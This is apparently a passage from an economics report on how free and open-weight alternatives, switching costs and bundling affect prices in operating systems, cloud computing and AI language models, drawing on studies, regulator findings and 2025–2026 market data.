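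If a customer will pay $10,000 for a working server and the operating system costs $3,000, the hardware maker can charge at most $7,000. If the operating system is free, it can charge up to $10,000. IBM, which sold servers and consulting, became one of the main corporate sponsors of Linux, a free operating system. Amazon rents out machines running free databases that it did not write. Taboga argues that a company gains when the products that complement its own are cheap, if it controls something customers can't avoid, such as distribution or infrastructure.

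### Browsers, servers and databases

Netscape sold the leading web browser of the mid-1990s to businesses for about $40 a copy, though many people used it without paying. Microsoft began giving away Internet Explorer in 1995, funding it from Windows sales, and later built it into Windows. Users need no server or specialist to run a browser and can switch to another in minutes, so Netscape could charge only for as long as its browser was better. Internet Explorer improved until that lead was gone. Netscape made its browser free in January 1998 and agreed to a takeover by AOL that November. The free price was not the only cause of Netscape's decline, as US courts later found that Microsoft had also used illegal restrictions to keep Netscape's browser off new PCs.

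Sun, Hewlett-Packard and IBM sold versions of Unix, an older operating system, with their own expensive machines. Linux worked much like Unix, so customers could switch to it on cheap PC hardware and bring their programs and skills with them. Sun started giving away its version of Unix in 2005 and agreed to a takeover by Oracle in 2009.

Microsoft continued to charge for Windows even though Linux was free. In the mid-2000s it listed the standard edition of Windows Server at $999, including access for five users. Red Hat, which packaged and supported Linux, charged about $350 to $2,500 a year per server, so over several years a company could pay more for supported Linux than for Windows.

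Comparing Amazon's rental prices excludes most of those support costs, because Amazon runs the same machine either way. Byrne and colleagues found a 29% discount for Linux servers, from a median coefficient of −0.34, so a Windows customer paid about 41% more for the same hardware. The largest discount in any quarter was 36%. Windows therefore still added substantially to the price between 2009 and 2016, even though customers could choose a free alternative from the same menu. The data don't show how many customers paid the higher price.

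The gap was wider for databases. The table compares prices on Amazon's database service with the standard edition of Microsoft's SQL Server.

| Database | Median coefficient | Price compared with SQL Server Standard |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL, free | −1.00 | 63% lower |
| Oracle, customer already has a licence | −1.00 | 63% lower |
| Oracle, licence included | +0.37 | 45% higher |

Amazon charged the same for a machine running MySQL as for one running Oracle under the customer's own licence. With a licence from Amazon, Oracle cost nearly four times as much, so about 75% of that bill was for the licence. The ratio is approximate because the medians may come from different quarters. PostgreSQL, another free database, has a median of zero, probably because Amazon didn't offer it in the early years. Its lowest coefficient, −1.38, is close to MySQL's lowest, −1.44.

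Oracle raised the list price of its top edition from $40,000 to $47,500 per processor in 2008, when MySQL, the free alternative, was 13 years old. Large customers negotiate big discounts, so the price they paid may have fallen. But a company that has written years of programs for Oracle's database has to rewrite and test them before it can leave, so the total cost of switching to a free database is far higher than the cost of running it. Oracle acquired MySQL when it bought Sun.

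### How Windows could survive against Linux

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat built a model to explain how a paid product can survive against a free one that improves faster. In each period a new group of customers arrives, and each customer either buys Windows at a price p or takes Linux for nothing. The keenest customer values Windows at a_W and Linux at a_L, and both values fall in a straight line to zero for the least keen. If a share q of customers buys Windows, the price is

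p = (a_W − a_L) × (1 − q)

An extra copy costs nothing to supply, so a seller that cared only about today's profit would set a price at which half the customers buy. If the most eager customer values Windows at $100 and Linux at $60, that price is $20. Without Linux, it would be $50.

Both values depend on past use. People who use an operating system report its faults, and outside programmers write more software for a popular one. The model measures the position of Windows by

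y = y_W − s × y_L

where y_W and y_L count past users, whose influence fades at a rate δ. The number s measures how much more a Linux user adds than a Windows user. It is above 1, since Linux users can repair the code themselves.

At a price of $20, half the new customers would choose Linux, which would improve faster than Windows until Windows lost its lead and Microsoft could no longer charge for it. If Microsoft is patient, it charges less than $20, keeps more of the customers and preserves the lead. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat prove that this strategy works however large s becomes. It fails only if the influence of past users fades so fast that Windows would fall behind even if Microsoft gave it away to every customer.

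Survival may not be worth much, however. For the lead to stay constant in the long run, the model's equations require

q = (s + δy) / (1 + s)

Suppose the lead in value is $40 and δy is 0.5. If s is 2, Microsoft has to win 83% of new customers and can charge $6.67. If s is 9, it has to win 95% and can charge $2. (In the full model, the lead also changes with s.) Windows stays on the market in both cases, but at a small fraction of the $50 Microsoft could charge without Linux.

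A large enough fixed cost of development can push Windows out of the market, and so can customers who will use Linux whatever Windows costs. If 10% of customers always choose Linux, and each improves it nine times as much as a Windows user improves Windows, then Linux improves as much as Windows does even when Windows is free and the other 90% use it.

The evidence for the model is thin, and neither of the two tests involves prices. In the model, piracy helps Windows by adding users who might otherwise choose Linux. Across 45 countries in 2001, Linux had a smaller share of server shipments relative to Windows where piracy was more common, but the result is significant only at the 10% level. In a sample of 22 countries, Linux did better where government bodies promoted open-source software.

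Datamation summarised the forecast as saying that Windows would stay dominant in the long term. That proved right for PCs but wrong for servers. By 2019, customers were running more Linux than Windows machines even on Microsoft's cloud. The large internet companies, which built their services on Linux from the start, behaved like the committed buyers in the model.

AI companies have less of an installed base to protect. One customer's use of a model does little to improve it for others, and customers move to newer models within months. Taboga thinks users' conversations and corrections do give the big laboratories an advantage, but can't say how long it will last.

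### Many hosts for the same model

The number of inference providers on OpenRouter more than tripled during 2025, and many of them host the same popular open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each in late 2025, and 137 with only one. Competition between hosts therefore keeps prices down for well-known models but does little to lower them for obscure ones.

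Hosts charge different prices for the same open-weight model, even a popular one. In the most extreme cases, the standard deviation of a model's prices across hosts reached 1.7 times the average, while closed models cost nearly the same everywhere. Bertrand's result requires identical products, but hosts sell the same model at different speeds. About 14% of hosts delivered text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Speed was the only feature that Demirer and colleagues could link reliably to price. Hosts can also store a model's parameters less precisely or accept only shorter prompts, which lowers their costs in ways that buyers may not notice.

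The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models cost users an average of about $0.13 per million tokens in 2026, after a 3.3-fold fall, and closed models about $0.70, according to the Chinese news report *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026). DeepSeek's own cost in February 2025 worked out at about $0.11 per million. The $0.13 and $0.11 figures cover different models and dates, but if costs had stayed at DeepSeek's level, the average host of open-weight models would be earning a thin margin, and hosts that have since become more efficient would be earning more.

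### How many customers have switched

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 85% to 91% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, depending on which other features are held constant. Estimates of how many customers chose the cheaper models vary far more.

| Source | What it measures | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens | about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August, 25% in December |
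| Taboga | Share of OpenRouter tokens outside the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 38% in January 2026, 77% in July |
| Menlo Ventures | Open-weight share of companies' tokens | 11% in 2025, 19% in 2026 |
| Databricks | Open-weight share of companies' tokens | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% by November |
| Ramp | Share of businesses using open-source or Chinese models | 3.6% |

The Databricks figures come from Blake (2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, and the Ramp figure comes from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which puts Anthropic's share of businesses at 42.4% and OpenAI's at 39.5%. Ramp counts firms, so it gives a company that sends a tenth of its work to an open-weight model the same weight as one that sends all of it. Ramp may also miss companies that run such models on an ordinary cloud account.

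OpenRouter's open-weight share is high because developers go there to find open-weight models. In December 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reported that this share had reached an equilibrium of roughly 30% of traffic. Within eight months, most of the traffic was going to models other than the four big American laboratories' closed models. Some of those other models are also closed, so Taboga's 77% overstates the open-weight share. The four laboratories' closed models still handled nearly three times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, while other models handled almost 16 times as many.

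Estimates from Menlo's September 2026 survey of 400 American decision-makers imply that open-weight models accounted for 19% of tokens but only about 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in reporting a small share for open models, but its growth figures are consistent with each other. Open-weight use grew 22.5-fold in a year and closed use 12.1-fold, which would raise an 11% share to 19%.

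### Why companies pay more for closed models

Benchmarks may miss quality that matters at work. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, the founder of a software start-up said that saving a few dollars wasn't worth spending two or three more weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than $0.50 with DeepSeek. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, the $9.50 saving pays for less than six minutes of extra correction. A small difference in reliability can therefore outweigh a 95% discount, though such a difference matters much less when a model is sorting emails with nobody waiting.

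Trust and data rules are a weaker explanation than they first appear. A bank can't easily send customer records to a Chinese provider, because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. But the bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending any data to the developer. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found such models more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere. Some buyers don't take this precaution. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that American companies were paying DeepSeek directly and sending their data through its platform, which worried Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian.

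Taboga puts more weight on what surrounds a model, such as search, coding tools, serving capacity, guarantees and legal responsibility. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, paused new subscriptions within days of the model's release in July 2026 because it lacked the capacity to serve them. K3 was also slow, producing 33 tokens a second, compared with 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 for Claude Fable 5. American subscriptions are also attractive on price. The start-up founder said he was getting tokens at a large discount, which he didn't expect to last.

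The rise from 7.3% to 30.9% in Databricks' data helps separate these explanations. Chinese law didn't change between July and November, and companies can't have built support teams that quickly. But better models arrived, and managers had started to worry about AI bills. In August, Kulp quoted PwC's chief AI engineer, who saw experiments but no use at scale. Many of those experiments may have turned into regular use over the autumn. However, Databricks' customers are heavy users of data software and probably switch more easily than most companies.

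Fortune (2026) gives two reasons for switching besides price. Companies can train an open-weight model further on their own data, and they can be surer that their data isn't training a competitor's product. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers did this further training in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

### The price war in China

DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Within days, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main model at 0.8 yuan (about $0.11) per million input tokens. Alibaba then cut the input price of one model by 97%, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two small models free the same day. Alibaba and Baidu also sell cloud computing, so cheap models could bring in cloud customers. DeepSeek had no cloud business to promote, and its founder said it priced slightly above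 cost.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for its comparable model. In April 2026 DeepSeek launched V4 Flash at $0.14 and $0.28, according to Woolf, the same prices as V2 two years earlier. Despite the price war, DeepSeek's cheapest list price had not fallen in that time, but buyers got a much better model for it, with cached input at $0.0028.

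Other Chinese developers raised their prices. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. A month later Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at $3 and $15. K3's input price was 21 times that of V4 Flash and the same as Anthropic charged for its mid-sized Claude models in 2025. K3 also used about twice as many output tokens as the typical model on the Artificial Analysis benchmark. Running the whole benchmark cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2.

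### Closed models moved towards the open price

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 for input, two months after DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.14, so DeepSeek's price alone evidently didn't worry OpenAI. By mid-July the top five models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). At the end of that month OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. The table uses the earlier agent mix, in which 95% of tokens are cached.

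| Model | Cost of a million tokens for an agent | Multiple of V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.011 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June 2026 | $0.195 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the July cut | $0.039 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.019 | 1.7 |

Luna's price went from 18 times DeepSeek's to less than twice DeepSeek's in three months. This comparison doesn't account for quality, and OpenAI's chart compared Luna with the larger V4 Pro. Anthropic's cheapest model still cost $1 for input in September, so it put no pressure on Luna's price, although the timing would also fit a response to Anthropic.

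Since September, OpenAI has priced its mid-tier Sol models at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than Moonshot charged for the open-weight Kimi K3 in July. Open-weight models are therefore no longer guaranteed to be cheaper, at least when bought from their own developers.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of R1 and K3, both Chinese models close to the best on sale.

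| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |

R1 came with claims of very low training and running costs, so investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. So far they have been wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. K3 came with no such claims and added one more supplier at a price that others already charged. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that depend on selling models, fell the most. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares barely fell or even rose, because they have other businesses in which a cheap model is useful.

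Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from companies that sell only a model to those that own distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships. Share prices are consistent with that view but don't prove it, because company results, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran all came in the same days in July. Anthropic and OpenAI were priced only through futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which fell 1.8% and 5.0% respectively. OpenAI cut Luna's price two weeks later, so the modest fall in its futures is poor evidence that it had escaped the pressure from open-weight models.

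### How far behind the free models are

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, with a score of 57. Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to GPT-5.5, a model from April, so K3 was about three months behind OpenAI. Before K3, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored about five points below the best closed model on the index. The lag depends on the kind of work. Taboga reports that only Claude Fable 5 beat K3 on a test of long office projects.

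When open-weight models lag closed ones by three months, buyers who need a new closed model's level of performance have no open-weight alternative for about that long. Most buyers don't need that level and can pay open-weight prices from the day the closed model launches.

### Whether companies will keep publishing

Volunteers and many companies maintain Linux, so it doesn't depend on any one sponsor. A handful of mostly Chinese companies produce nearly all the strong open-weight models. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%, while Meta's Llama received 7%.

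Chinese developers have had good reasons to publish their model weights. Stanford HAI traces the practice to 2022, when American controls on advanced chips arrived a month before ChatGPT and many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights attract many users, which helps developers improve the models and attract more. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese governments also subsidise computing for eligible firms.

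Those reasons for giving models away weaken as a developer gains customers who would pay. Rival hosts can undercut Moonshot with its own model, without having paid to train it. Moonshot had annual revenue of about $300 million in June and was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Shareholders may ask why it gives its main product away. Alibaba has less reason to stop giving models away because it can sell the computing needed to run them.

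The US government could also reduce the supply of free models available to American buyers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese models, while Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed a letter supporting open ones. Restrictions on American models can have the opposite effect. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks in June, at about the time Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to fill any gap, because every free model needs chips. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, but these are small and don't compete with their flagships.

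Open-weight developers may also find it harder to keep up. In February Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use as training data. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. Closed developers now hide most of their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Taboga adds that copying a model's answers works badly on long tasks. If the copy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and can't recover, it completes ten steps correctly 90% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

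Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If every developer stopped releasing open models tomorrow, hosts could still sell access to the existing ones for little more than the cost of the chips, and closed sellers could charge more only for work that needs a better model.

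## What stops prices falling in cloud computing and in AI

A cheap alternative lowers prices only if customers will move to it. Fewer than 1% of cloud customers in the UK change provider in a year, and the two largest providers have long earned high returns there. AI customers can move more easily. Several things still help AI companies keep their prices up, but so far most have helped them keep customers without stopping the fall in token prices.

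### Why loyal customers pay more than new ones

A switching cost is the money or time a customer spends, or the risk it takes, to move to another supplier. Suppose two cloud providers offer the same service, and each spends $1,000 a year to serve a customer. Moving between them costs the customer $300, mostly in engineers' time. Provider B can't charge less than $1,000 without losing money, so switching to B would cost a customer of provider A at least $1,300. A can therefore charge up to $1,300, even though its service is no better than B's.

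That extra $300 makes it worth paying to win a new customer. If customers stay for two years, A and B will compete for new ones until the first-year price drops to $700.

| | Price | Cost of serving | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $700 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| Second year | $1,300 | $1,000 | $300 |
| Both years | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

The customer pays $2,000 in total, the same as if moving were free. A high price for existing customers therefore does not show that a seller is making excess profits, unless few rivals compete for newcomers or the discounts for newcomers are smaller than the later markup.

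The result also changes if a seller has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose A has 100 customers in their second year. At $1,300 it earns $30,000 from them and attracts nobody new. If $900 would attract newcomers, A would lose $100 on every customer this year but earn $300 on each newcomer next year. The lower price is better only if it attracts more than 200 newcomers, twice the number of customers A already has. A seller therefore has good reason to cut its price when its market is multiplying in size, but may do better to leave it alone when the market is growing more slowly.

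### Cloud prices after 2016

In December 2016 Amazon cut the price of its standard storage to $0.023 a gigabyte per month for a customer's first 50 terabytes, and it was still charging that in 2025. Byrne and colleagues found that Amazon's storage prices fell 17.3% a year from 2009 to 2016. If that decline had continued, the price would have been under half a cent by mid-2025. Inflation reduced the real price by about a quarter. Amazon also added cheaper kinds of storage for data that customers rarely read, so the average gigabyte probably costs less than the standard rate.

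Other prices moved both ways. In February 2024 Amazon began charging $0.005 an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 internet address, which had been free while in use. In June 2025 it cut the prices of some servers with Nvidia chips by up to 45%.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found the same mixture when it investigated the cloud market. Its inquiry group concluded in *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The group reported these market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area combined.

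| Provider | Computing, storage and networks | Services for building and running applications |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital (the return that investors require) for several years. High returns normally attract new competitors, but a newcomer would have to spend heavily on data centres that it could not easily resell, and its average costs would be higher than those of the two leaders.

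Very few customers were moving between the existing providers either. Large customers were more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they usually spent most of their money with one. The CMA found that many customers thought the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits, so satisfaction with their current provider may not fully explain the low switching rate.

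One cost of switching cloud providers was the egress fee, a charge for moving data out. If a provider charges $0.02 a month to store a gigabyte and $0.08 to move it out, a rival that charges 10% less for storage saves the customer $0.002 per gigabyte each month, so the customer needs 40 months to recover the egress fee. A company that uses two clouds together pays egress fees whenever it moves data between them.

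Technical differences also raise the cost of switching providers. Each provider has its own features and interfaces, so customers can't easily compare services or replace one with another, and engineers trained on one cloud may not know another. Even if customers could take their data out for free, they would have to rebuild and test their programs.

The inquiry also found that Microsoft's software licences made it harder for other clouds to compete. Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. If Microsoft charges Amazon $90 for software that it sells to its own cloud customers for $80, Amazon must lose $10 on the software or charge more for the software and cloud service together. Microsoft can then keep a customer without offering a better or cheaper cloud.

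The inquiry cleared agreements in which a customer promises to spend a certain amount in return for lower prices, because rivals could still compete for that customer profitably. It also accepted the free credits that the big providers give to new customers, but warned that larger credits could harm smaller rivals.

The inquiry calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. It didn't estimate how much they were actually overpaying.

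### The companies' objections and the regulator's response

Amazon and Microsoft rejected the findings, saying that the regulator had ignored "clear evidence of robust competition" and that the market was "dynamic and competitive", according to BTW Media. Their claim has some support, since Amazon's share of basic computing services fell after 2020 while Microsoft's and Google's grew. But sellers can compete hard for new customers while charging existing ones more, as the two-provider example shows. The companies' objection also does not explain why returns stayed high for so long.

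The inquiry group had recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on how they do business. On 31 March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary changes from them instead. The law firm Steptoe called the deal exceptional because it came before the CMA had begun any investigation into whether to give them that status.

Microsoft had already dropped its fees worldwide for departing customers, according to The Stack. It then agreed to let departing UK customers also move data over its private network for free, and Amazon added free transfers for UK customers switching services. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had connected their data centres directly to Google's and were offering AI tools to help customers move.

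The regulator has also asked both companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to run the same systems on each. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reports that the regulator sent developers a questionnaire on these points, with answers due by 3 December. The regulator plans another review in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation.

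Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, doubt that dropping exit fees will do much for competition, and point out that the largest providers bundle their products. The inquiry's findings support their doubts, since customers still have to do the technical work of moving after the fee is gone. None of these changes has been in place long enough to show an effect on prices.

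A separate case covers Microsoft's software licences. The CMA announced in March that it would investigate Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for these products. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. Microsoft disagrees and says its products work openly with others, according to Stanciuc. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

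### Which of these barriers exist in AI

A company that uses a language model through an API usually keeps its own data, so it has no large store of files to move when it switches providers. Requests to different models also have similar formats. Customers of an aggregator such as OpenRouter can switch models without setting up a new connection, and coding tools such as Cursor let programmers pick a model from a menu. Demirer and colleagues found that people using the same coding tool chose different models at the same time.

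The main cost of switching is checking that the new model works. Prompts written for one model may work badly on another, and a company may have built its tests around the old model's typical output. Suppose an engineer who costs $4,000 a week needs two weeks to adjust the prompts and check the answers. If the new model is 30% cheaper, a company that spends $10,000 a month on tokens earns back the $8,000 in under three months. A company that spends $1,000 a month needs more than two years, and by then sellers will have replaced both models.

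Large customers therefore have the most to gain from switching providers and matter most to the sellers. Taboga cites a report that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) compiles surveys of how businesses buy AI. In one, 11% of business teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Even the 11% is more than ten times the switching rate in the UK cloud market, although the surveys don't measure quite the same thing.

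Market shares changed much more than those switching figures would suggest. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% to 40%, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The switching figures and the market shares can both be right because most of the spending was new. A business that kept its old work with OpenAI and gave its new coding work to Anthropic would change the market shares without counting as having switched.

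Switching costs do less to hold up prices in a fast-growing market, because they protect only the work a seller already has. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew about 46-fold in the year to November 2026, so there were about 45 tokens of new work for every token of old work. UK cloud customers' spending grew only about 30% from one year to the next. In the two-provider example, a lower price for everyone was worthwhile only if newcomers outnumbered existing customers by more than two to one. AI sellers would therefore have had good reason to cut their prices even if none of their existing customers could leave.

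### Do businesses really use several models?

Costa reports a January 2026 survey in which 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% in mid-2025. He argues that the labs' products complement each other, so businesses add suppliers and rarely replace them. He also warns that the two most cited surveys come from Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, and Menlo, which has a stake in Anthropic.

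Usage records suggest that many companies using several AI models do most of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues studied companies that bought models through Microsoft's cloud. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used only one model in a given month, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most of the others still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were trying out other models rather than dividing their work between them.

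The two sets of findings are compatible, since a survey counts a small trial the same as a model that does most of a company's work. Microsoft's cloud also sold mostly OpenAI models at the time, so its records provide little evidence about switching between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Having a second supplier ready may affect prices more than using it heavily. The bank JPMorgan gave more than 200,000 employees a single portal that can work with different outside models, because it did not want to be "beholden to any one model provider". A company like this has already done much of the security and contract work, so it can move more of its tokens to another supplier more easily and use the threat of doing so to bargain for a discount.

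In the weeks around a release, Anthropic's new models competed mainly with its older ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model grew. Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on models from OpenAI or Google. Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its early use from the previous Sonnet.

Those charts cover only about 20 days on each side of a release. Over the rest of 2025, Google and xAI each overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter, so customers who stayed with Anthropic for a month may not have stayed all year. Some customers didn't even move to the newest version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained popular after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price.

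Li, He and colleagues (2026) also found that customers kept using older versions of models after newer ones came out. Their paper, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied a service that gives customers access to open-weight models from many hosts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early users of a model stayed with it far longer than people who arrived later, and attributed this to a good fit between the model and the users' work. They also noted that new open-weight models could win substantial use within weeks, which they took as a sign that switching was easy.

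People who use chat assistants often use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people. Of the 170 active users with complete answers, 82.4% used at least two assistants, and the average was 2.83. Respondents were unusually interested in technology. Many assistants also have free versions, so using three may cost nothing. The survey is therefore better evidence that people can switch assistants than that they would switch to save money.

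### Models suited to different work

Sellers can charge more than their costs even when switching is free, if their products are good at different things. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all twelve kinds of work they tracked in 2025. Google's models led in just over half of them, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, saw similar differences in its own tests, according to Costa. It originally used only OpenAI's technology, but in 2025 it found that seven models beat its original system. Google's Gemini was best at drafting, and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now sends different tasks to different companies' models.

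Sellers that lead in one kind of work have not always been able to charge much for it. Translation was the most concentrated category on OpenRouter. Its concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares) was close to 8,000, about the same as in a market split 88% to 12% between two sellers. Yet translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results). Translation needs little intelligence, so a seller that raised its price would have lost customers to many other adequate models.

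Coding offers better evidence that a seller can charge more when customers prefer its product. In Menlo's 2025 survey, Anthropic received 54% of business spending on AI coding. During 2026, its customers paid nearly double OpenAI's average price per token. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's average stayed near $0.90 from June to early September while OpenAI's kept falling. Anthropic's advantage in coding has probably helped keep its prices above OpenAI's, but the company still joined in the autumn price cuts.

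Models also differ in style. A programmer may want short, technical answers, while a customer-service company may want friendlier ones. Taboga thinks such differences make models with similar test scores imperfect substitutes. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much extra customers will pay for a style they like.

### Agent tools and memory

Agent products may be harder to leave than a plain API. A company that uses Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex has to train its staff, connect the tool to other systems and give it permission to read and change the company's code. Taboga counts these steps among the switching costs that protect the American AI companies, and argues that complete systems earn higher margins than models alone.

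So far these tools have not stopped the price of agents' tokens from falling. Anthropic, for example, has cut the price of cached input. Some customers have also left. According to Roytburg, Microsoft cancelled its Claude Code subscriptions as companies tried to control their AI spending.

Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 as evidence that customers pay to avoid switching. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, while open-weight models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. (He describes the closed models as six times as expensive, but these prices make them about eight times as expensive.) However, OpenRouter is one of the easiest places to switch models, so the difficulty of switching is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Customers were more likely paying for better or more reliable answers. By July 2026, most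 OpenRouter traffic no longer went to the big American companies' closed models.

Chat assistants can also remember past conversations and a user's preferences, which the user may lose by switching. If the memory is worth $5 a month to a subscriber, a rival with an equally good assistant has to charge $5 less to win them over. The survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* found that 8.6% of ChatGPT users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31.1% of Claude users. Most people started with ChatGPT and had nothing to switch from, so these figures don't show that memory keeps them there.

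The monthly price of a chat subscription has been much steadier than token prices. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's standard paid plan at $20 a month in February 2023 and still charged that at the end of 2025. Users' reluctance to lose a chatbot's memory of them can't be the main reason, because Anthropic also charged $20 when it launched its own plan in September 2023, before it had many subscribers to lose.

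### Subscriptions

A flat fee weakens price competition in another way. A programmer who has already paid $200 for the month pays nothing extra to use the remaining allowance, so switching even to a rival that charges $0.02 per million tokens would cost more. To win that programmer, the rival has to offer a better plan when the subscription renews.

Subscriptions have kept monthly fees steady, but the amount of work a fee buys has grown, as it did after OpenAI's July price cuts. Business customers are moving towards paying by use, which gives them a price per token to compare with other sellers' prices.

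### Bundles with cloud contracts and office software

Many large companies promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider in exchange for a discount. Suppose a company has promised Amazon $1 million this year, expects to use only $900,000, and would lose the unused $100,000. If the contract counts AI models towards the total, the company can buy $100,000 of Claude through Amazon at no extra cost. An equally good model bought elsewhere for $50,000 would add $50,000 to its spending. A company that would have spent the full $1 million anyway does not have this reason to prefer Amazon.

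Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud companies' marketplaces, but this seems to have affected customers' choice of seller more than the price they pay. Claude Opus 5 had the same standard price on the big clouds as from Anthropic, and its successor was cheaper. The CMA found in 2025 that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected AI to become more important.

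Adding AI to office software has had a clearer effect on prices. Microsoft raised the price of its household Office subscriptions in January 2025 when it added AI features to them. Businesses pay for more than 20 million seats of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to Costa. A customer who gets an AI assistant with Word and Excel has less reason to pay for another one, much as buyers of Office had less reason to pay for WordPerfect. The UK regulator plans to examine whether Microsoft's customers can freely choose other AI tools.

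AI companies have also offered very low prices to win important new customers. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency agreed to deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic would charge each federal agency $1 and Google would charge $0.47. These offers resemble the first-year discount in the two-provider example. But agencies can use all three products, so none of the companies can count on keeping them as customers if it raises its price later.

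### Charging for finished work

If AI companies charged for results, as OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to, they would take the risk that a task needs more tokens or several attempts.

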